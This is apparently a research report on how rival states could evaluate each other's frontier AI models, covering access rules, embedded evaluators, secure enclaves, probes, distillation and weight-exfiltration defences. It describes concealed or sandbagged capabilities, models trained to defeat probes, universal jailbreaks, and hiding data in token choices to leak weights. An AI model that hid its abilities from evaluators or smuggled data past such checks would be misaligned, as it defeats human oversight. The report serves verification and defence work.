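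The laboratory reported that no model had crossed a red line, and that none had crossed the yellow line for computer attacks. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. The laboratory's access supports this finding better than the one on computer attacks, because testing through a public service does not show the most that the American developers could do with the same models.

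American testers had an easier job because several Chinese companies publish their weights. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found that the DeepSeek models performed worse. The gap was largest in software and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Because the weights were open, DeepSeek could not limit or watch the tests. CAISI could also have fine-tuned the models to look for the upper limit of their abilities, which the Chinese laboratory could not do with the closed American models.

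CAISI's conclusion was a comparison, which only requires that testers treat both sides' models fairly. That is hard because American testers know American models and their scaffolds better, which could lower the Chinese models' scores. The US government's interest in showing that American models are better could also have biased the comparison. AISI and CAISI were more cautious in their joint assessment of Kimi K3, calling their results preliminary.

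### Rules about access

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that a company can meet this with the current "best practice", with "the state of the art", or with more innovative methods, which they match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. They also find that the code does not specify what each means in practice. The code is more specific about time, giving 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most five business days.

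Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 92 of the EU's AI Act is binding. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents provided are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, which are those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may request access through an API (the interface other software uses to query the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons and a deadline, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these powers since August 2026.

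Article 92 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal right for one jurisdiction to test another's models, since most of the companies it affects are American or Chinese. It does not mention weights by name, and the Commission and a developer could argue at length about whether "technical means" covers activations or fine-tuning. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop its AI Office held on how qualified and independent such evaluators should be.

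The power rests on the size of the European market, which gives companies that want to sell there a good reason to comply. But the Act covers models placed on that market, so it may not cover a model that a developer reserves for its own staff or its government. An evaluating state would worry most about those models.

Evaluators have also written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that the non-profit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing. It forbids the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and includes a checklist of conflicts of interest to disclose.

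Under AEF-1, the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim they make, so queries may be enough for one who only reports a success rate. But the standard lets evaluators decide what access is sufficient, and they want the developer to invite them back.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the conflict-of-interest rules. The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left or have a job offer. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the review there, and the checklist entry for simultaneous employment still read "No". METR disclosed the talks outside the checklist.

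Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not forbid a competitor of the developer from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any stake the competitor owns. This would matter between states, because a rival's evaluators have no wish to please the developer, but their government may want a certain answer, such as one that justifies a larger military budget. A host could reasonably ask them to publish enough of their method for others to repeat the test.

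### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to bringing in outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and report the terms of their access. Later in September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

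Apollo made the main argument for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have usually seen only the finished model, shortly before its release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Testing the model also doesn't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

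Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the conditions in the open letter. Anthropic also agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that this access excludes user data, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance. McCandlish described METR's earlier review of research speed as separate from this commitment.

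OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. The table combines the terms from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI's announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
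| Apollo Research | whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | six staff for four months; selected models, training checkpoints and monitoring records | publishes what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | checkpoints, training records and monitoring records for that run | one run only, which is narrower than METR had proposed |
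| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks; a handful of models, with their raw reasoning | publishes nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | the internal workings of models during training | model internals, through Goodfire's own software | works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. In the same report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. According to thezvi, three safety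 researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the terms are a retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for the company to hide things.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised, but some of the access goes deeper than any earlier outside tester is known to have had at OpenAI. For example, an evaluator who can sample checkpoints from throughout a training run could see whether an ability disappeared shortly before release, which would be a strong sign of concealment.

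All four assessments cover alignment and safeguards rather than the most a model can do, so their findings will not give a foreign government an upper bound on a model's skill at computer attacks. Apollo's plan is the most useful one to copy. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or refute each of a developer's specific safety claims. A host state could likewise declare in writing that its model cannot write browser exploits, then give a rival's team the access needed to test that claim.

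The attestation rule could also carry over to evaluations between rival states. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A host state could refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting a military secret, but an evaluator who can record which questions the host declined to answer could still tell its government which parts of the conclusion rest on testing and which on trust.

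## Prototypes that let an evaluator work on the model without the weights

An evaluator who could examine the model's internals would depend less on the host's written statements. A rival state is unlikely to get a copy of the weights, but remote white-box access doesn't require one. The evaluator writes a program, the host's computers run it alongside the model, and the evaluator receives only the results both sides have agreed to release. The program could read activations, train a probe or fine-tune the model, and then return a single score. Engineers have built several systems that do part of this, mostly for scientists and cooperating companies.

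### Two sides with secrets

The host state wants to hide the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that a leading commercial model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, and that its owner may keep the weights even from some of its own staff. The evaluating state wants to hide its tests because the host could train its model to fail them if it knew the questions, and because some tests may contain unpublished exploits.

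The computer that runs the model during an evaluation has to hold both the weights and the tests. If the host state owns that computer, it can read the tests and report any result it likes. If the evaluating state owns it, it can copy the weights. Each side may also suspect the other of tampering with the chips. Companies can rely on contracts and courts to deal with this double secrecy problem, but rival states cannot.

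### Interfaces for outside researchers

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed that developers build a "research API", a more open version of the interface that customers use. Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 safety papers to find out what it should offer. They recommended that it return logits, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions of a model available, and give researchers information about the model's training. They also recommended that it offer families of related models that differ in size or training. An evaluator could use such a family to look for concealed ability, which might show up as a large model scoring below its smaller relatives.

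Bucknall and Trager's core recommendations do not include reading or changing activations. The researchers thought this might become important for evaluation, but disagreed about whether a host could offer it safely. One thought that outsiders could map which parts of a model matter for a behaviour without seeing the underlying numbers. Another objected that any such tool would reveal the number and size of the model's components. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing them.

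The paper gives no costs because the researchers built no interface. One scheme it mentions comes from OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. The evaluator receives a mock version of the system, writes and debugs the test code on it, and then sends the finished code to run on the real system. A host could read the code before running it.

### Sending an experiment to the model

The closest working example of remote white-box access is a research service for open-weight models, described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024). It combines NNsight, a programming tool, with the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded and ready to use.

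A researcher writes code that specifies a place inside the model and what to do there. NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which performs them while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving. In one example, the code gives Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the", sets three of the model's internal values to 10, and has it predict the next word. The change makes the model invert its meaning and produce, for instance, "lie" instead of "truth".

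Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed a simple experiment on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The server added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, and from 3 billion parameters upwards it was faster than running the model on the researcher's own allocation of a computing cluster. They also ran a pilot with a 405-billion-parameter model. Petals, an earlier system, sends activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back. This was much slower and would also take the activations off a host's servers.

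NNsight supports gradients, changes to the weights and training loops, so it covers most of what Casper and colleagues include under remote white-box access. A wary host might prefer a list of operations to a free-form program, because the host can check a list more easily before running it.

NDIF hosts models whose weights anyone with permission can download, so it has little need to stop users from taking them. Its safeguards mostly prevent one user's experiment from disturbing another's. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to offer the same access to closed models, but a company would then have to limit what users could save in order to protect the weights. It would also have to reveal the model's layout, because researchers need to know which layers exist before they can refer to them. NDIF's users trust its server to run their experiments, but a foreign evaluator would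 have no way to tell whether a host's server had done so.

### Fine-tuning at a distance

Fine-tuning services usually take a file of examples and return a trained model. Bucknall and Trager describe two deeper kinds of control, which let a researcher supply a custom loss function or train the model by reinforcement learning. With such controls, an evaluator could direct each basic step: running the model on examples, computing the gradients, updating the weights, and sampling new answers.

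In reinforcement learning, the training process needs only a score for each attempt. An evaluator could therefore download the model's attempts to write an exploit, run them against target software on its own computers, and send back the scores. The host would never receive the target software or the grading program, but it would see the prompts, attempts and scores, which might be enough to work out what the evaluator was looking for.

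The host could also cheat by skipping most of the training and reporting that it had finished. An evaluator could check for this by adding invented facts to the training data, such as the telephone numbers of imaginary people, and asking the model about them afterwards. If the model had not learned them, the evaluator would know that the training had not worked. A host that spotted the invented facts could train on them alone, so the facts would have to look like the rest of the data.

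No one has tested this kind of control against a hostile host, and its overhead for a leading model is unclear. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed only model loading and a simple replacement of activations.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a processor. It encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. It can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software it has loaded. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer controls, so anyone can check that the statement came from a genuine enclave.

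Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to test a model in five steps:

1. The enclave loads published software and creates an encryption key. It then signs an attestation with the key and a hash of the software, which is a short number that would change if anyone altered the software.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they have inspected.
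3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this enclave can open them.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The enclave signs a second attestation, which ties the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave, on Amazon's cloud, had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they had to compress the model. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. Their paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but their table shows that this figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. At the enclave's speed, a run of 50 million tokens, the larger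 budget in AISI's hacking tests, would take more than 300 days. They expect that an enclave with a GPU could bring the extra cost down to about five times.

The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of the MMLU questions right, while the uncompressed one got 58.9%. Leaving out answers that the grading software could not read would raise the compressed model's score to 57.4%. An auditor who received only the overall score would not know that much of the gap came from the format of the answers. The auditor also could not tell from a score of zero on ExploitBench whether the model had refused, run out of tokens or lacked the ability. The enclave could also release transcripts, but more information would then leave the host's control.

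The protocol also relies on a regulator, who agrees on the test code with the auditor. Rival states have no regulator that both would trust, so the host would have to either run code it hasn't read on its weights or insist on reading the code first. Reading it first would probably work, because standard test code reveals little and the evaluating state could still keep its questions secret.

### Pilots with working developers

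OpenMined has tested this approach with AI developers. In its earlier work on social media, outside researchers studied private data from the video platform Dailymotion in 2023 without seeing it, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025). For *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, published in December 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They used a secure enclave on an NVIDIA H100 GPU to test an open-source model, instead of Anthropic's own, on a biology dataset that AISI hosted.

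In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described "double-blind" evaluations of a Gemini model in an enclave on Google's cloud, which kept the weights and the test data private to their respective owners. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that the unpublished test prompts came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. A foreign government body therefore tested an American company's closed model with secret questions.

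The published descriptions mention only prompts, so the pilot appears to have protected both sides' secrets during a black-box test rather than giving the evaluators remote white-box access. Google owned the cloud that ran the enclave, which Singapore could accept but a rival might not. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

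### Whether the chips would withstand a state

An enclave's guarantees depend on the security of its chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that secure evaluation is nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but current hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that advanced AI could kill everyone and wants an international halt. NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and nobody has tested AI chips in real use for long enough to be confident in them. If the weaknesses in current chips can't be repaired, Scher and Thiergart think a solution could take several years.

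In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* repeated the judgement that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. It is an informal retelling of the 2024 report with no new hardware tests, so it doesn't show whether the chips have improved. Schnabl and colleagues give further reason for caution, citing three published attacks on enclaves, including one that tampers with how the machine addresses its memory.

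A successful attack could harm either side, depending on who has the machine. A host that extracted the signing key could sign false results, and one that read the enclave's memory could see the tests. If the machine were in the evaluating state, that state could use the same attack to steal the weights.

The evaluator must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese evaluators testing an American model on an American chip would be relying on an American company's signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But every additional enclave receives the weights and the tests, and a single broken one could leak them. The host is therefore likely to want fewer enclaves than the evaluator does.

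### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a hidden model produced its test results. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that weights with this hash give this answer to the question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip.

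To produce a proof, the developer has to rewrite every step of the model's arithmetic as equations, which is very slow for large models. South and colleagues' largest language model had 250,000 parameters. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte file, although checking it took less than 3 seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, which is only a rough guide, proving one token from an 8-billion-parameter model would take nearly three years. The measurements are from 2024, but proof systems would have to become many thousands of times faster to be usable on a leading model.

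South and colleagues suggest reducing the work by having the developer answer every question immediately and prove a few of the answers later at the evaluator's request. If the developer had falsified one answer in ten, it would have a 4% chance of passing 30 random checks.

The method hides the model's weights from the evaluator but doesn't hide the evaluator's questions from the host, because the host needs them to produce the proof. In South and colleagues' system, the proof also reveals the model's general architecture.

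### A jointly verified data centre

States could also prevent tampering by running the test in a building that neither side controls alone. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing special verification hardware in ordinary data centres and building a "mutually verified data center", possibly in a neutral location, for computations that have to protect secrets. They believe that, with serious effort, states could use such a scheme to verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years.

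The host state and the evaluating state would both inspect the machines and software before the test, and neither could enter the site alone afterwards. The host would bring encrypted weights, the evaluating state would bring encrypted tests, and only the agreed results would leave. Anyone attacking a chip's hardware would then have to get past the other side's guards. Harack and colleagues recommend "transparent infrastructure; secret test content", which would let the host read the evaluation software but not the questions.

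They also rate rules on what data centres compute as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious work. That rating is for monitoring a state's computing in general. A centre that tests a few declared models would be a smaller project, so it might be ready sooner, though it would need enough chips to run the largest models and train them further.

Scher and Thiergart think that a mutually trusted data centre may suit deeper tests, such as fine-tuning, better than enclaves, because an evaluator makes many decisions during such work. With an enclave, the two sides would have to agree in advance on every piece of code and on every result that could leave. Evaluators in a shared building could adapt as they went. However, the host would have to move its weights off its own premises, which an enclave in its own cloud would not require, and let foreign experts work beside the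 model. Arms inspectors have also faced the questions of how much information such experts could take away and whether devices that display only a simple answer could prevent it.

### A remote probe that returns one score

Suppose a model has written no working exploits, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model can at least recognise exploitable code. The evaluator prepares 1,000 short pieces of code, half with a flaw an attacker could use, and labels each one. It sends the host a program that runs the model on every piece and records 4,096 activations at one layer. The program trains a linear probe on 800 pieces and tests it on the other 200. The host returns only the probe's test accuracy, which is 90%.

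A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 800 labels perfectly, even random ones, so the program has to test the probe on new pieces of code. Random guessing would get about 100 of the 200 right, give or take 14, so a score of 180 is very unlikely to be luck. The 95% confidence interval for the probe's accuracy on code of this kind is about 86% to 94%.

If the number is genuine, the activations contain information that separates flawed code from sound code, though, as with any probe, the model may not use it. The result is far from showing that the model could write an attack. The probe may even have learned something trivial, such as that the flawed pieces are longer. The evaluator can check this at home by training a simple classifier on the text alone. If the classifier also scores close to 90%, the probe has shown little about the model.

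A score of 52% would be consistent with guessing and would mean only that this probe found nothing at this layer. A host that wanted its model to look weak would prefer this result, and could make up the number because the probe would run on its own servers. The evaluator could keep the 200 test labels secret, ask for the probe's answer on each piece and score the answers itself. The host could then raise the score only by working out which pieces were flawed, but could still lower it to about 50% by answering at random.

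A high score is quite credible, since the host had no reason to fake it. A low score is weak evidence unless something besides the host's word supports it. The table shows what the host could still falsify under each design.

| Where the program runs | Report a false score | Feed the probe altered activations | Train the model beforehand to defeat probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's ordinary servers | yes | yes | yes |
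| Enclave that the host cannot break | no | no | yes |
| Enclave that the host has broken | yes | yes | yes |
| Host's servers, with a zero-knowledge proof (tiny models only) | no | no | yes |
| Jointly verified data centre | no, if the inspections worked | no, if the inspections worked | yes |

None of these designs prevents the cheating in the last column, because the host alters the model before the test begins. The enclave would correctly run the evaluator's program on the altered model and sign its score of 52%. But if the evaluating state could keep its dataset secret until the weights were locked, the host would have to hide the model's knowledge of many kinds of flaw without ruining its ability to program.

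## What an evaluator could carry away

A host state also has to worry that the evaluator will leave with more than a test result. With black-box access, the evaluator takes away the model's outputs, some of which are immediately useful. If the model finds an unknown flaw in real software during a test, the evaluating state learns of it. If the testers find a universal jailbreak, as AISI did with GPT-5.5, a rival state could keep it secret and use it on the commercial product. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to prepare a real cyberattack. The evaluating state could also train its own models on the outputs, which is the risk that American companies and officials complain about most.

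Grey-box access can also reveal facts about the architecture, such as the model's width. Full probability vectors are more informative training data than text, and an evaluator with access to a fine-tuning service can learn how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards.

An evaluator who holds the weights has the whole product permanently, and a third country might steal that copy. Remote white-box access avoids handing over the weights, but the evaluator's program can still read them, and the evaluator could try to extract them by hiding them in the program's results.

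### Why test transcripts make good training data

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original method, from 2015, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Commercial services don't return all those probabilities, so developers today usually train the student to predict the teacher's text.

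The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows steps that the student can imitate on other problems, while a bare answer to a maths problem covers only that problem. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the difference using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student. It reports that the student solved 3.4% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark after training on questions and answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from three commercial models. On MATH, a harder benchmark, reasoning raised the score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The student had scored below 1% on GSM8K before this training, so part of the gain may come from learning how to lay out an answer.

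Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today* that developers often find good prompts harder to get than good answers, and that distillation is probably most useful when a developer enters a field where the teacher model is far ahead. Both points apply to a capability evaluation, because the evaluator has already written difficult tasks, can often grade them automatically, and tends to choose fields where it fears the rival is ahead. Transcripts in which the model succeeds are therefore both the evaluator's best evidence and the best material for training a student model. Transcripts of failures are much less useful as training data.

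### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

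Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It described this evidence without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also used the case to argue for chip export limits it already supported. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google's complaint involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

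In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

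Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese firms. Xinhua's account does not address the alleged use of proxies to get around American companies' restrictions.

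The spokesperson also accused the United States of double standards, because some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Sequoia, an investment firm, points out that this was legal because Kimi is an open model, whereas American developers forbid equivalent use of GPT or Claude. American companies also copy one another. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

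### How much distillation transfers

Independent estimates of how much distillation helps are rougher than the accusations suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models distilled from it. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 94% on MATH, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, compared with R1's 72%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 84% on MATH but only 34% on GPQA. Epoch AI calls the wider evidence "patchy" and guesses that distillation could let a developer get close to the leading models with several times less computing power, but doubts that it would make up for having ten times less.

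Lambert responded to Anthropic's claims in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in his newsletter, Interconnects. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the data that Moonshot and MiniMax collected at 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect.

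By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek's exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into the smaller models took about 4 billion tokens. So an amount of data that can greatly improve a weak model may help a developer very little if its models are already strong. A host state therefore has more to fear from a rival that is far behind, at least in the field being tested.

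Lambert also explains why a developer cannot copy a leading model just by training on its answers. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's text can't replace those attempts. Researchers have also found that training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the model being trained worse. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much if they lost access to American models.

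In April 2026, a White House memorandum stated that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the full performance of the original, though they can seem to on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1. But a distilled model that beats the original at a skill must have learned some of that skill elsewhere, so GLM 5.1 is weak evidence about how much distillation transfers.

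### How much data each kind of access releases

The amount of data that leaves the host's computers is a rough guide to what an evaluator could hide in it. A complete copy of a model with a trillion one-byte weights is one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Text is far smaller. A service can send each token as its number in the vocabulary, which takes two bytes for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens and slightly more for a larger one.

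The table shows how much data a billion output tokens would produce, assuming two bytes per number, a model 4,096 values wide and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| What the evaluator receives | Size for a billion tokens | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 GB | 1/500 |
| Text and one log-probability per token | 4 GB | 1/250 |
| Activations from one layer | about 8 TB | 8 times |
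| Full logit vectors | 200 TB | 200 times |

If a host allowed transfers as large as those in the last two rows, an evaluator's program could send the weights instead of activations or logits, and the file sizes would not reveal the substitution. The activations and logits do not themselves contain the weights.

Text is a much narrower channel. A thief who controlled the server could hide data in the choice between words to which the model gives nearly equal probability. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested such leaks, and the fastest carried 0.18 bits per token. At that rate, a billion tokens would hide about 23 megabytes, roughly a forty-thousandth of the weights.

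The same text could be much more useful as training data. Ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, with AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 20.5 billion tokens. Most of those would be input to the model. If a tenth were its output, the evaluator would have about 2 billion tokens, half of what it took to distil R1. But all of it would concern one narrow skill, and much of it would record failures.

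### Defences and their cost to the evaluator

The simplest protection for the weights is a cap on outgoing data. With a limit of 10 GB for the whole evaluation, an evaluator could take home 5 billion tokens of text but at most a hundredth of the weights. The host would have to track the total across all evaluations, since evaluators could otherwise take out a full copy over a hundred of them.

A 10 GB cap still allows some work on the model's internals. Recording 4,096 activations for each of 1,000 pieces of code takes about 8 megabytes. Full logit vectors would reach the cap after only 50,000 tokens, so the evaluator would have to analyse them on the host's computers and keep the results. The evaluator also cannot store activations in bulk to study later with better methods.

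The host can also check that outgoing text came from the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The model's random choices depend on a starting number, the seed, so the host logs every question, answer and seed. A separate computer then reruns a random selection and looks for words the model would have been unlikely to choose with that seed. It has to allow for small differences because chips do not always round numbers the same way.

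Rinberg and colleagues tested this on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On one of the larger models, the method cut the information that a thief could hide to below 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing the weights of a one-terabyte model from a server that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The guarantee assumes that nobody tampers with the logs or the checking computer, predicts which answers it will rerun, or gets the data out by another route.

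False alarms are a serious problem if the evaluator is a rival state, because an alarm amounts to an accusation of theft. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used the 2025 detector as a simple alarm, it went off on at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers and missed one kind of attack altogether. Their own method adds up weak evidence over many answers and produced no false alarms in these tests. It can still miss leaks that are too slow to make stealing the weights practical but fast enough to carry a small secret, such as a password.

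The evaluator gives up some secrecy with this check, because the host has to log the questions. The check is also harder if the evaluator has fine-tuned the model or altered its activations. The checking computer then has to make exactly the same changes, or honest answers will look suspicious.

The host can round log-probabilities. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 changes a token's probability by at most about 5%. The errors partly cancel over a longer answer, so the probability of a 100-token answer would typically be off by about a third, which an evaluator could accept in most tests. Coarse rounding would make the model's width harder to work out, but it would not stop anyone from training another model on the text.

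The host could protect the text itself by withholding the model's reasoning. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences that change a model's output before a student model learns from it, and measured how well the student did on three benchmarks. Deleting the reasoning cut the effectiveness of distillation on maths to 46% of its normal level. In every other case, effectiveness stayed between 93% and 103%. The students learned from a model of the same family, and the attacker did not try to get around the defences.

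The host could also rewrite the reasoning so that student models trained on it perform worse. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this lowered the scores of even already capable students. But an evaluator who checks the reasoning for deliberate underperformance, as METR did with GPT-5, would then be reading text the host had edited.

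Letting evaluators read the reasoning on the host's premises would avoid this. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries already use, including supervised reading rooms, escorts, staff screening, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and a ban on wireless connections. But the evaluators would have to work without most of their colleagues and tools, and bring any secret tests into a rival's building. They would also remember what they learned and report it to their government.

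Finally, the host can limit queries or tokens. Either limit weakens any conclusion that the model lacks an ability, because the evaluator sees fewer failures or has to cut the longest tasks short.

Limiting how many successful transcripts the evaluator may keep would do less harm. A lower bound needs only one verified success, so the evaluator could grade everything on the host's premises, keep a few successful transcripts and delete the other successful ones. The evaluator needs to study the failures for signs of poor elicitation, and those transcripts are the least useful for training.

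### Official tests and commercial use

An official evaluation would probably add little to what customers can already extract from a widely sold model. The 2 billion tokens in the ExploitBench example are about 1% of the 150 to 400 billion that Lambert attributes to Moonshot and MiniMax. An evaluating state that wanted training data could buy access through resellers, as the agencies say Chinese companies do, without negotiating an inspection.

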